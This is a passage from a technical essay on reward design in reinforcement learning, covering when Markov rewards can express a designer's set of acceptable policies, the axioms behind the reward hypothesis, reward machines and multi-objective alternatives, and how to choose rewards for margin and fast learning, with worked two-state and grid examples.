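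In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not realise some of the SOAPs. The fraction they could realise fell as the SOAPs grew larger, and most strikingly as the SOAPs became more spread out. Range realisation succeeded clearly more often than equal realisation. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

We can predict much of this by counting, if we assume that every policy visits every state. The default environment has 3⁴ = 81 policies, which form 3,240 possible pairs. By the switching test, a pair is realisable only if its two policies differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. All of these have an equal realisation, because Alice can allow both policies' actions in the state where they differ and one action in every other state. By the allowed-actions test from Skalse and Abate, equal realisation works for every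 single policy, 10% of pairs and 0.13% of sets of three. It never works for sets of five, because the number of allowed policies is a product of four whole numbers between 1 and 3, which cannot equal five.

The effect of spread follows from the same count. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads in a state, the action there is replaced with one of the three, chosen at random. If the chance of heads is 10%, two policies differ in at most one state about 98% of the time. If the coin always lands heads, the figure falls to 11%.

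The gap between the two kinds of realisation is harder to explain. Any pair of policies that passes the switching test has an equal realisation, so the gap should appear only with three or more acceptable policies. The paper's appendix gives two as the default number of acceptable policies, but it also describes drawing that number at random between one and the total number of policies, so it is hard to tell which sets produced the gap.

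The two-state example is small enough to check completely. Of its 15 possible SOAPs, 13 have a range realisation, and 9 of these also have an equal one. The four that have only a range realisation are the sets of three policies. The two that have neither are the pairs of policies at opposite corners of the rectangle.

These fractions don't measure how often a real designer's task will have no Markov reward. A designer's acceptable policies usually share a purpose, whereas policies in a random set rarely have anything in common. If every policy visits every state, only 2,401 of the default environment's about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible SOAPs have an equal realisation. But those 2,401 include every task that Alice could write as a list of allowed actions in each state, which may be most of the tasks she wants.

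### Which axiom fails

The certificate explains a failure in terms of visits. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, explains it in terms of the designer's preferences. They start from preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories of what the agent observes and does. Four of their axioms are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to characterise expected utility:

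- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence:* mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility u for each history. They also guarantee a reward for each step, namely the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that came before. For a Markov reward, the paper adds a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with one extra step t at the beginning. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

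u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. The main theorem, which the authors have also formalised in the proof checker Lean, is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, where r is a Markov reward function and the discount may vary from step to step.

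XOR violates the fifth axiom. Let A be the step "a₂ in s₁" and B the step "a₁ in s₁". After a₁ in s₀, Alice prefers A, so we must have u(A) > u(B). After a₂ in s₀, she prefers B, so we must have u(B) > u(A). The contradiction needs both cases, but the printed argument covers only the first, which is consistent with the axiom on its own.

No Markov reward can express a task that ranks one policy above another when the two differ only in unreachable states. Such a task violates the paper's assumption that policies with the same outcomes rank equally, so the axioms don't apply to it.

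Miura, by contrast, suggests that impossible SOAPs violate independence. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different lotteries. A coin toss between π₁₂ and π₂₁ produces different histories from a coin toss between π₁₁ and π₂₂, so Alice can prefer the first without violating independence. But the two coin tosses have the same visitation distribution, so if she judges lotteries by visits alone, she has to rank them equally, but independence requires her to prefer the first.

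The axioms can't replace the linear program as a test for a particular task, because they allow the discount to vary and Alice works with a fixed γ. Suppose she ranks π₁₁ above π₁₂ but π₂₁ equal to π₂₂, because she stops caring what happens once the agent takes a₂ in s₀. Her preferences satisfy all five axioms, with a discount of 0 after that step. With γ fixed at 0.5, the first comparison requires a₁ to earn more than a₂ in s₁ and the second requires them to earn the same, so the program returns ε = 0.

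The axioms also cover histories that a particular environment may never produce. A general preference for continuing in the same direction violates the fifth axiom because it makes the best next move depend on the last one. But in the grid without slips, when the agent starts in the corner, a Markov reward function can express this preference, provided that Alice accepts all the policies that behave alike.

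## What to do when no Markov reward fits

When the program returns ε = 0, Alice can weaken the task's constraints, let the reward depend on more than the current state and action, or give up maximising a single reward. Each option departs further from the original problem than the one before.

### Asking for less

The smallest concession is to accept range realisation instead of equal realisation. In the two-state example, this makes the set {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁} realisable, but the good policies no longer all have the same value. The identity V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) implies that the value of π₁₁ exceeds that of π₁₂ by exactly as much as the value of π₂₁ exceeds that of the bad policy, π₂₂. Alice therefore makes the good policies more unequal when she separates them further from the bad one.

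The XOR task, which accepts only π₁₂ and π₂₁, has no range realisation either. Alice can still look for rewards that break its constraints as little as possible. She fixes a margin m > 0, gives each comparison its own violation variable ξ ≥ 0, and requires

V(π) − V(β) ≥ m − ξ

for each good policy π and bad policy β. The new objective is to minimise the total of the ξ's, weighted by how much each comparison matters to her. (A tie needs two violation variables, one for each direction.) Since the total can't fall below 0, the rewards no longer need a bound. Without one, the smallest total is 0 exactly when the task is realisable.

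For XOR, let x = 4/3 g₀ and y = ⅔ g₁, where g₀ and g₁ are again the rewards for a₁ minus the rewards for a₂ in s₀ and s₁. The four comparisons become

- π₁₂ over π₁₁: −y ≥ m − ξ₁;
- π₁₂ over π₂₂: x ≥ m − ξ₂;
- π₂₁ over π₁₁: −x ≥ m − ξ₃;
- π₂₁ over π₂₂: y ≥ m − ξ₄.

The left-hand sides add up to 0, so the violations add up to at least 4m. Setting every reward to 0 attains this minimum, with a violation of m in each comparison. So does any other choice of rewards for which x and y lie between −m and m. The table shows three of the solutions for m = 1.

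| g₀ | g₁ | ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃, ξ₄ | Total | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | all four tie |
| 3/4 | 3/2 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 4 | π₁₁ (bad) |
| 3/4 | −3/2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 4 | π₁₂ (good) |

The last row is a reasonable compromise, because a reward-maximising agent ends up with an acceptable policy. The second row makes a bad policy optimal. Both have the same total violation, so minimising it doesn't identify a useful compromise.

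Unequal weights break the tie, but not always in the way Alice would want. If she doubles the weights on the two comparisons that involve π₁₂, the last row becomes the only solution. If she instead considers π₂₂ the worse failure and doubles the weights on its two comparisons, the second row becomes the only solution, and the agent learns π₁₁. If either good policy would do, she can avoid the problem by running the program for one of them alone, as before.

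Minimising the largest violation is no better. If an impossible task has only strict comparisons, as XOR does here, the largest violation is always at least m, and setting every reward to zero already achieves m.

Alice could also try to satisfy as many comparisons as possible. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002) study this problem for general systems of linear inequalities in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*. They point out that to make a system feasible, one must delete at least one constraint from each minimal set of conflicting constraints. XOR has two such sets, one about the choice in s₀ and one about the choice in s₁, so at most two of its four comparisons can hold. The second and third rows of the table both satisfy two, so counting satisfied comparisons doesn't separate them either.

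Maximising the number of satisfied constraints is also harder than minimising total violation. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Amaldi and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can always satisfy at least half the maximum number. This holds for reward comparisons because, given any rewards under which no two compared policies tie, either those rewards or their negatives satisfy at least half the comparisons.

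Reward comparisons have the form R · (ρ − ρ′) > 0. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) treats inequalities of this form as a case of the maximum feasible subsystem problem. For linear systems in general, violating as few relations as possible is NP-hard even when every right-hand side is 0, according to *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (1995).

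Visitation vectors are a special kind of data, so these results don't necessarily apply to every reward-design task. But the problem is hard even with one state if Alice's list may contain loops, as it might if several people contributed comparisons. With one state, each policy is an action, and the problem is to delete as few arrows as possible from a directed graph so that no loops remain, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

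### Adding memory to the state

In the XOR task, the right action in s₁ depends on what the agent did in s₀. Alice can add that information by making each new state consist of the old state and the agent's previous action, with "none" at the start. She then gives a reward of 1 for an action that differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise.

The policies π₁₂ and π₂₁ now receive rewards 0, 1, 1, 1, …, for a discounted return of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. The policies π₁₁ and π₂₂ receive no reward. The two good policies tie and both bad ones are worse, so this is an equal realisation of the task, which previously did not have even a range realisation. The reward function is still Markov, but the environment now has five states instead of two.

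The larger environment also has 32 deterministic policies instead of 4, because the agent can now react to its own last action. Alice has to decide which of the new ones she accepts. They cause no problem here, because all eight optimal policies behave like π₁₂ or π₂₁.

If the agent in the grid remembers its last move, it chooses an action in 37 states instead of 9, and the number of policies rises from 262,144 to about 2 × 10²². A reward of −1 for changing direction then realises "always move in the same direction", even with slips, provided that Alice accepts every policy that behaves like one of the original four.

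The agent must also be able to observe the memory. Otherwise the reward for a₂ in s₁ appears to be 1 on some visits and 0 on others for no reason, and standard learning algorithms assume that this doesn't happen.

A reward machine is a general way to add such memory. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them based on which propositions in a list are currently true, and a reward for each move. The XOR task needs three machine states: "start", "last action a₁" and "last action a₂". Moves between the last two have a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0.

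The agent's policy depends on the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) defines the product environment, whose states are these pairs. Rewards in this environment are Markov, so standard learning algorithms work again, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out. Alice's linear program also works again, with one unknown reward for each pair and action. She has to choose what the machine remembers, but the program can compute the rewards.

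Whether a reward machine can track a task depends on its inputs. In *RM-VLM* the propositions describe the environment's state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces the propositions with direct tests on the state variables. Neither version can track the XOR task in the two-state example, because the agent passes through the same sequence of states whatever actions it takes. Alice needs either a machine that also reads actions, like the one defined in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, or a state that includes the last action.

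Alice may prefer to write a formula and have software build the machine. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, start from a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "reach a, and at that point or later reach b". Their Boolean monitor is an automaton that gives a reward of 1 once the formula is satisfied and 0 before that, so the learner gets little feedback along the way. Their quantitative monitor lets propositions be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and its reward is the degree to which the formula holds so far. It tracks this with registers. For "eventually b", for example, a register holds the highest value of b so far. In their experiments, the quantitative monitors did at least as well as the Boolean ones at completing the task, and better in some environments.

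Adalat and Belardinelli also prove that the quantitative monitor's states and transitions grow only linearly with the length of the formula, and they state that a memoryless policy on the product is enough. But their product combines the environment's state with the monitor's state and leaves out the registers, which the reward depends on. With the formula "eventually b", an agent that has already visited b and one that hasn't can be in the same product state, yet the first earns 1 and the second 0. The rewards are Markov only if the state also includes the register values, which the linear bound doesn't count.

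Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Suppose the start state leads to x or y with equal probability, the agent picks one of two actions there, and the run ends. Alice accepts a policy only if it picks different actions in x and y. A coin toss between the two good policies produces the same histories, with the same probabilities, as a coin toss between the two bad ones, so no reward can rank both good policies above both bad ones. This happens because no single run shows what the agent would have done in the other state.

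### Several rewards with thresholds

This last task has a solution if Alice stops maximising a single number. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura uses d reward functions, each with a threshold cᵢ. A policy is acceptable if its start-state value under each reward function is at least that function's threshold.

Miura's example is XOR with γ = 0.9. The first reward function gives 1 for a₂ and 0 for a₁, with a threshold of 2. The second gives −1 for a₂ and 0 for a₁, with a threshold of −8. Together they require the discounted number of times the agent takes a₂ to be between 2 and 8.

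| Policy | Discounted uses of a₂, γ = 0.9 | Passes? | Discounted uses of a₂, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 0 | no | 0 |
| π₁₂ | 4.74 | yes | 2/3 |
| π₂₁ | 5.26 | yes | 4/3 |
| π₂₂ | 10 | no | 2 |

The thresholds depend on the discount. At γ = 0.5, the only policy that passes the same two thresholds is π₂₂, which Alice rejects. Thresholds of ½ and −3/2 would work instead.

Miura proves that suitable rewards and thresholds exist if and only if no bad policy's visitation vector is a mixture of the good policies' vectors. The earlier condition for a single reward function was stricter because it also covered mixtures of bad policies. Each reward function gives one dividing line across the rectangle of policies, and separating the good policies from the bad ones in the XOR task takes two lines.

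Since a deterministic policy's vector is a corner of the set of visitation vectors, every set of deterministic policies has such reward functions, unless a good policy shares its vector with a bad one. At most one reward function is needed per bad policy. The one for a bad policy β can be −1 whenever the agent takes the action β would take, and 0 otherwise. Then β has the lowest possible value, −1/(1 − γ), and every policy that behaves differently has a higher value, so a threshold just above the minimum excludes only β.

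That could mean 261,632 reward functions for the grid task with 512 good policies. Far fewer are often enough, but Miura leaves an algorithm for finding them to future work.

Thresholds on expected values also admit random behaviour that Alice may not want. For example, an agent could toss a coin once to choose between π₁₁ and π₂₂, then follow that policy forever. Its visitation vector is the midpoint between those of π₁₂ and π₂₁, so it passes any thresholds that both good policies pass, even though every run follows a policy that Alice rejects.

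### What other objectives can express

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines, temporal logic and several kinds of multi-objective reward. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may choose actions at random but depend only on the current state. The discount is part of the objective, so the designer may choose it.

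Richer-looking formalisms often turn out to have gaps of their own:

- *Temporal logic* makes each run either true or false. If nothing in the environment is random, it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies, such as reaching the goal, standing still and walking into the fire.
- *Long-run average reward* ignores any finite beginning, so it can't favour reaching the goal in five moves over reaching it in fifty.
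- *Reward machines* and Markov rewards give nearly equal values to nearly equal policies. The other two formalisms need not, so they can express some rankings that these can't.

As the second point shows, average reward and Markov reward can each express rankings that the other can't, so neither is more expressive. Abel and Ho's summary of goal languages, however, lists average reward as more expressive.

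Applying a function to the return of each run can rank policies differently from applying it to the expected return. In the XOR task, suppose the reward is 1 for a₂ and 0 for a₁, with γ = 0.5, and Alice scores a value v as −|v − 1|. Both good policies score −1/3 and both bad ones −1, whichever way she applies the function. An agent that chooses each action by a fair coin toss has an expected return of 1. If Alice scores the expected return, this agent gets 0, which is higher than both good policies. If she scores each run and then averages, it gets −½, which is between the good and bad policies.

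If the function is unrestricted, the first approach can represent any scoring of individual runs, and the second, given enough reward functions, can represent any scoring of visitation vectors. Subramani and colleagues show that the second can express an objective that the first can't, which is to make some outcome at least 50% likely, with no preference among higher probabilities. But to be fully general, the second approach needs one reward function for every possible transition, and an unrestricted function may be impractical to specify, let alone optimise.

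Skalse and Abate prove three limits on single Markov rewards, and they matter to different degrees for a designer like Alice.

Their first result is that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes, for example, strict priorities, where the second reward matters only when the first is tied. However, the theorem applies to rankings that include random policies. If Alice ranks only deterministic policies, there are finitely many values, so she can add the second reward with a weight small enough that it never overrides the first.

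In the two-state example, suppose the first reward gives 1 for a₁ in s₀ and the second gives 1 for a₁ in s₁. Under their sum, π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂ have values 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, which is the order required if the first reward has strict priority. A stochastic policy can violate this priority. The policy that takes a₁ with probability 0.9 in s₀ and always in s₁ has value 1.87, higher than π₁₂, although it does worse on the first reward.

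The second result is that, for γ ≥ 0.5, no Markov reward can express a risk-averse utility of another reward's return across all trajectories. This is because if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, each return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. It may be possible in a particular environment, and Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped one, where the state reveals everything that has happened.

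The third result covers tasks about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Every such task has an equivalent Markov reward in any one known environment, but usually no single reward works in all environments. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments. Alice knows her environment, so she can work out which states the agent can return from.

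### Objectives on the distribution of returns

Risk-sensitive tasks need some memory of the reward collected so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a number to the state, called the stock. The designer picks its starting value c₀, and after each reward r the stock c becomes (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. The agent can then optimise properties of the distribution of c₀ plus the return, such as the average of its worst outcomes or its expected distance from a target.

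The method uses dynamic programming, which builds good long-run behaviour out of one-step decisions. It tracks whole distributions of returns instead of expected values, and it has guarantees only for some objectives. With discounting and no time limit, these require that multiplying all returns by γ never reverses a preference, and that small changes in the distribution have limited effects on the score. Expected distance from a target meets both conditions. The probability of exceeding a threshold fails the second. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0, in which the agent may keep postponing the one rewarding action because the total would still end up above 0 after any finite delay.

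They also trained an agent to reach particular scores in the video game Pong, using the stock to specify the target. When there is discounting and no time limit, it remains open whether their method can optimise anything other than the expected value of a function of the return.

XOR shows a risk in this approach. Suppose a₂ earns a reward of 1, c₀ = −1, and the agent's goal is to bring the total as close to 0 as possible. This ranks the four original policies correctly. But an agent that sees its stock can do better than all of them by taking a₂ only on the first step. That brings the stock to (−1 + 1)/0.5 = 0, and taking a₁ from then on keeps it there. This agent uses both actions in s₀, which Alice never wanted. The stock can also take infinitely many values in an endless run, so the environment is no longer finite.

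### Whether to give up Markov rewards

The main argument for keeping Markov rewards is computational, since they suit dynamic programming and therefore most existing planning and learning algorithms. Abel and Ho observe that much of the history of Markov rewards has little to do with what they can express. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of their own most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general, although they did not study this. Abel and colleagues add that a reward can represent the immediate worth of a situation, like a price, which makes it easier to reason about combinations and repetitions.

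If no Markov reward expresses a task, better reward design can't help, which is the argument for using a different kind of objective. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and risk, so a designer whose task involves one of these need not force it into a single reward function. They leave open how much an agent could lose by maximising a Markov reward that only approximates the task.

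If Alice knows her finite environment, she has less reason to abandon reward functions than these theorems suggest, because she can often add a small memory and keep everything else, including the linear program. She has the most reason to abandon them when the task compares choices that never occur in the same run, when the agent may act at random and she cares how it randomizes, or when the memory would be impractically large.

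## Choosing among the rewards that satisfy the task

If a task with at least one strict comparison is realisable, infinitely many reward functions realise it. Alice can double all the rewards or add the same number to each without changing any comparison, and some less obvious changes also work. The program returns one of these functions, determined by its objective.

An agent that maximises reward perfectly will behave acceptably under any reward function that satisfies the task. The choice still matters because real agents learn gradually and may stop learning before they reach the optimum.

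### The feasible reward set

In inverse reinforcement learning, the feasible reward set of a policy is the set of rewards that make it optimal. Kim and colleagues describe this set geometrically. The policies' visitation vectors form a polytope, and each reward function defines a direction. The optimal policies are those whose visitation vectors lie furthest in that direction. The directions in which a given corner lies furthest form its normal cone.

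In the two-state example, the solid is the rectangle with the four policies at its corners. Only g₀ and g₁ matter, where gᵢ is again the reward for a₁ minus the reward for a₂ in sᵢ. The cone for π₁₁ consists of all rewards with g₀ ≥ 0 and g₁ ≥ 0. On its boundary, where g₀ or g₁ is 0, π₁₁ ties with another policy, so if Alice accepts only π₁₁, she needs a reward from the interior.

A reward function that gives every state-action pair the same reward lies on the boundary of every cone. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only the optimality constraints may return such a function. They therefore pick the rewards that maximise the gap between the demonstrated behaviour and a baseline policy known to be worse. But if Alice wants π₁₁ and uses π₁₂ as the baseline, the gap is ⅔g₁, so g₀ could be 0 and π₂₁ would tie with π₁₁. When there is no natural baseline, Kim and colleagues suggest a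 policy that picks each action by a coin toss. The gap is then ⅔g₀ + ⅓g₁, and maximising it makes both g₀ and g₁ as large as the bounds allow.

### Margins at the start and in each state

The program so far has maximised ε, the smallest gap in start-state value. Ng and Russell proposed a different objective in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, based on action gaps. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Their program maximises the sum of the action gaps over all states, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards:

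Σ [Q(π, s, π(s)) − max Q(π, s, a)] − λ Σ |R|.

The first sum is over states, and the maximum is over actions other than π(s). The second sum, known as an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of all the rewards. The designer chooses its weight λ ≥ 0.

The constraints require π to be optimal. Ng and Russell wrote them for rewards that depend only on the state, so R has one entry per state. Let P be the transition matrix under π, and P(a) the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The values under π are V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. The policy's own action is at least as good as a in every state if PV ≥ P(a)V, entry by entry. Substituting for V gives

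(P − P(a)) (I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

This condition is linear in R and is necessary and sufficient for π to be optimal from every state. In the two-state example, where state rewards can't distinguish between policies, P and P(a) are identical, so every R satisfies the condition.

Alice can use a linear program even though the objective looks nonlinear. She adds one unknown per state, requires it to be no larger than the policy's advantage over each alternative action, and maximises the sum of these unknowns. She can handle the absolute values by writing each reward as the difference of two non-negative numbers and penalising both. Zhu and colleagues solved the program for the earlier 16 × 16 grid in 1.65 seconds.

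To compare the two objectives, take the variant in which a₂ keeps the agent in s₁, and suppose Alice accepts only π₁₂. The agent should take a₁ in s₀, move to s₁ and stay there. With γ = 0.5 and state-action rewards, the action gaps are

- R(s₀, a₁) − R(s₀, a₂) in s₀;
- 3/2 R(s₁, a₂) − R(s₁, a₁) − ½ R(s₀, a₁) in s₁.

The table shows the solutions when rewards lie between −1 and 1, listed in the order (s₀, a₁), (s₀, a₂), (s₁, a₁), (s₁, a₂).

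| Objective | Rewards | Gap in s₀ | Gap in s₁ | Start-state margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest start-state margin | (½, −1, −1, 1) | 3/2 | 9/4 | 3/2 |
| Sum of gaps, λ below ½ | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Sum of gaps, λ between ½ and 1 | (0, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 5/2 | 1 |
| Sum of gaps, λ between 1 and 3/2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3/2 | 0 |

The first row gives a₁ in s₀ a reward of only ½, because the bad policy π₁₁ keeps going back to s₀ and collects this reward more often than π₁₂ does. Raising it to 1 would make the first choice clearer but would also increase π₁₁'s return more than π₁₂'s.

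The reward in the last row fails Alice's task because both actions in s₀ lead to s₁ and earn nothing, so π₂₂ is as good as π₁₂. Ng and Russell's constraints allow ties, and a reward can maximize their objective with a gap of 0 in one state if the gap in another is large enough.

The L1 penalty is meant to simplify rewards by encouraging a reward function that is non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a threshold λ at and above which all-zero rewards are optimal, and they recommend a λ just below it to get the simplest non-zero rewards. In the example the threshold is 3/2, so following their advice gives the row with the tie. Their advice suits their purpose of explaining observed behaviour but not Alice's purpose.

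She can get simple rewards more safely in two steps. First she finds the largest ε, which is 3/2 here. Then she fixes an acceptable margin, such as half the largest ε, and minimises the sum of absolute rewards subject to that margin. With half, the result is (0, −¾, 0, ¾), which has two non-zero rewards and no ties.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 taxonomy, gives a different remedy. In its version of the program, the policy's action must beat each alternative by at least 1 in every state, and a slack variable measures any shortfall. A tie therefore counts as a shortfall of 1, even if the gaps elsewhere are large. The program is quadratic instead of linear but still convex, so standard solvers can handle it.

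### Averaging over the set, or asking the designer

Maximising a margin selects an extreme point or an edge of the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead propose averaging all the suitable rewards when someone has seen an expert act in one environment and must choose a policy for another. They sort existing methods by how they handle uncertainty about the expert's true reward function. Some methods use an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, which may not be the right one. Others optimise for the worst reward function in the set, which can make the policy too cautious and the calculation hard. A third group minimises the average loss.

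The average loss is easy to minimise because values are linear in rewards. The loss of a policy π under a reward function R is the best achievable value minus π's value, R · ρ. The best achievable value doesn't depend on π, and the average of R · ρ is π's value under the average reward function, or centroid. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the optimal policy for the centroid.

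The feasible set is unbounded, so one has to decide which part of it to average over. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, giving equal weight to all the suitable rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others. In the variant above, a reward function drawn at random from this range makes π₁₁ optimal with probability 5/18 and π₁₂ with probability 4/18, although nothing in the draw seems to favour either. To correct this, they stretch the range so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share, and they derive a formula for the centroid of each share.

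The bias between policies hardly matters to Alice, because she already knows which policy she wants. Averaging over the simple range for π₁₂ gives her (¼, −3/8, −¼, 11/24). This reward has a start-state margin of 1.18 when scaled up until its largest entry is 1, and the maximum is 1.5. This average, the centroid, is never on the boundary when the set has an interior, so it avoids ties, but it isn't designed to help an agent learn.

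All these criteria choose between reward functions on mathematical grounds. Alice may also have preferences that she hasn't stated. If π₁₁ is her only acceptable policy in the original example, her task doesn't determine whether π₁₂ should beat π₂₁. Asking her would settle it and rule out some of the remaining rewards.

Shi and Knox use such questions to narrow down the weights in a reward function. They choose each question so that its two possible answers divide the set of remaining weights through the middle. The middle can be defined as the analytic centre, which is the point that maximises the product of its distances from all the constraints so far. It can also be defined as the volumetric centre, which makes more use of the set's shape, so each question tends to remove more volume.

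With either centre, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/e), where n is the number of weights, R the size of the initial region and e the error the designer will tolerate. Each halving of e adds only a fixed number of questions, but the total grows faster than linearly with n. The method therefore suits a reward function with a handful of terms better than one with a separate number for every state-action pair, and Shi and Knox expect n to be small. Their paper covers the process and its theory but includes no experiment on how well designers answer the questions.

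### Designing rewards for fast learning

Two reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, studied this with a 4 × 3 grid like the one described earlier, except that moves slip sideways 20% of the time. They drew about 10 million random reward functions, each assigning every state a number between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal. They then trained an agent with Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of these 5,000. The number of steps on which the action the agent currently rated best matched the target policy varied widely from one reward function to another.

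They attribute much of the variation to how far ahead the agent must look. Each reward function has what they call a subjective discount, the lowest value to which γ can be lowered from the environment's own value with the target policy remaining optimal at every step. This number only describes the rewards, and the agent still learns with the original γ. A low subjective discount means that even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly.

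For example, suppose Alice wants π₁₂ in the variant, and the rewards are (0, −1, 1, ¾). In s₁, a₁ gives a reward of 1 but returns the agent to s₀, whereas a₂ gives ¾ and keeps it in s₁. The action gap in s₁ is ¾(1 + γ) − 1, which is positive only if γ is above 1/3. These rewards satisfy the task at γ = 0.5, and their subjective discount is 1/3. The rewards (½, −1, −1, 1) from the table make a₂ the better action in s₁ at any discount, so their subjective discount is 0.

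Among the 5,000 random reward functions, those with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning, although the match wasn't perfect. Sowerby and colleagues therefore built a linear program that takes both the real discount γ and a lower one, γ̃. It maximises δ subject to

- V(π, s) ≥ Q(π, s, a) + δ, computed with γ, for every state s and every action a other than π(s);
- the same inequalities computed with γ̃;
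- rewards between −1 and 1.

The values are again linear in the unknown rewards, but the weights are discounted visits counted from each state in turn, not just from s₀. To find a low subjective discount, one solves the program for different values of γ̃. Because the action gaps can shrink towards 0 as γ̃ falls, Sowerby and colleagues also require δ to be at least 0.01.

Unlike the ε in Alice's program, this δ is the smallest action gap in any state and counts every state equally. ε is the start-state margin, which multiplies each gap by the discounted number of visits to that state, so a decision that the agent reaches late contributes little. In the earlier case of a state that the agent can't reach before step 30, ε was below 10⁻⁸ at γ = 0.5, but δ could still be large. A learner in that state has to tell the two actions apart regardless of the discounting over earlier steps, so δ is the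 better guide to learning. It is also a stricter requirement, since it requires the right action even in states the agent never visits.

With state-action rewards, Alice wouldn't need the program. The largest possible δ is always 2, reached only by giving a reward of 1 for the target action in every state and −1 for any other action. To see why 2 is the limit, take the state with the lowest value, v. A wrong action there is worth at least −1 + γv, so the gap is at most 1 + (1 − γ)v. This can't exceed 2, because v is at most 1/(1 − γ). The subjective discount of these rewards is 0, and the agent can learn from immediate rewards alone.

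Such a reward function is just a copy of the policy, with one entry for every state and action. The problem is interesting only if the designer wants something simpler, so Sowerby and colleagues restrict rewards to states or to a few features of states.

In the grid, the reward could take three values, one for ordinary cells, one for the goal and one for the fire. The usual values are −0.04, 1 and −1, and the program returned −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Across 100 runs of 100,000 steps each, the designed rewards produced an average of 88,364 correct actions per run (about 88%), compared with 83,666 (about 84%) for the usual ones. When the designed rewards are rescaled so that the goal is worth 1 again, the reward for an ordinary cell is −0.036 and the reward for the fire is −1.63, so the main change is a harsher penalty for the fire.

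However, when Sowerby and colleagues designed a reward function for each of several values of the subjective discount γ̃, learning was fastest at an intermediate value, not the lowest. They suggest that optimising for a moderate horizon may act as regularisation, but they don't test this explanation.

### What worked in the 60-state chain

Sowerby and colleagues' other environment is a row of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The agent starts at the left end, moves one state left or right at each step, and should walk to the goal at the right end.

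The simplest reward function gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest action gap is 0.0024, at the far left, where wasting one step delays the goal from step 59 to step 60 and lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05. If the reward is instead 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end. This lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ (0.0485), twenty times as much. The program's reward function combines the two, giving 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and has a gap of 0.0509.

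The table gives the subjective discounts, using the requirement that every action gap be at least 0.01.

| Rewards in the chain | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none, since the gap is too small |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.925 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.924 |
| The same, but −0.7 at each of 19 subgoals | 0.951 |
| Separate rewards for the 19 subgoals, chosen by the program | 0.823 |
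| A separate reward for every state, chosen by the program | 0.213 |

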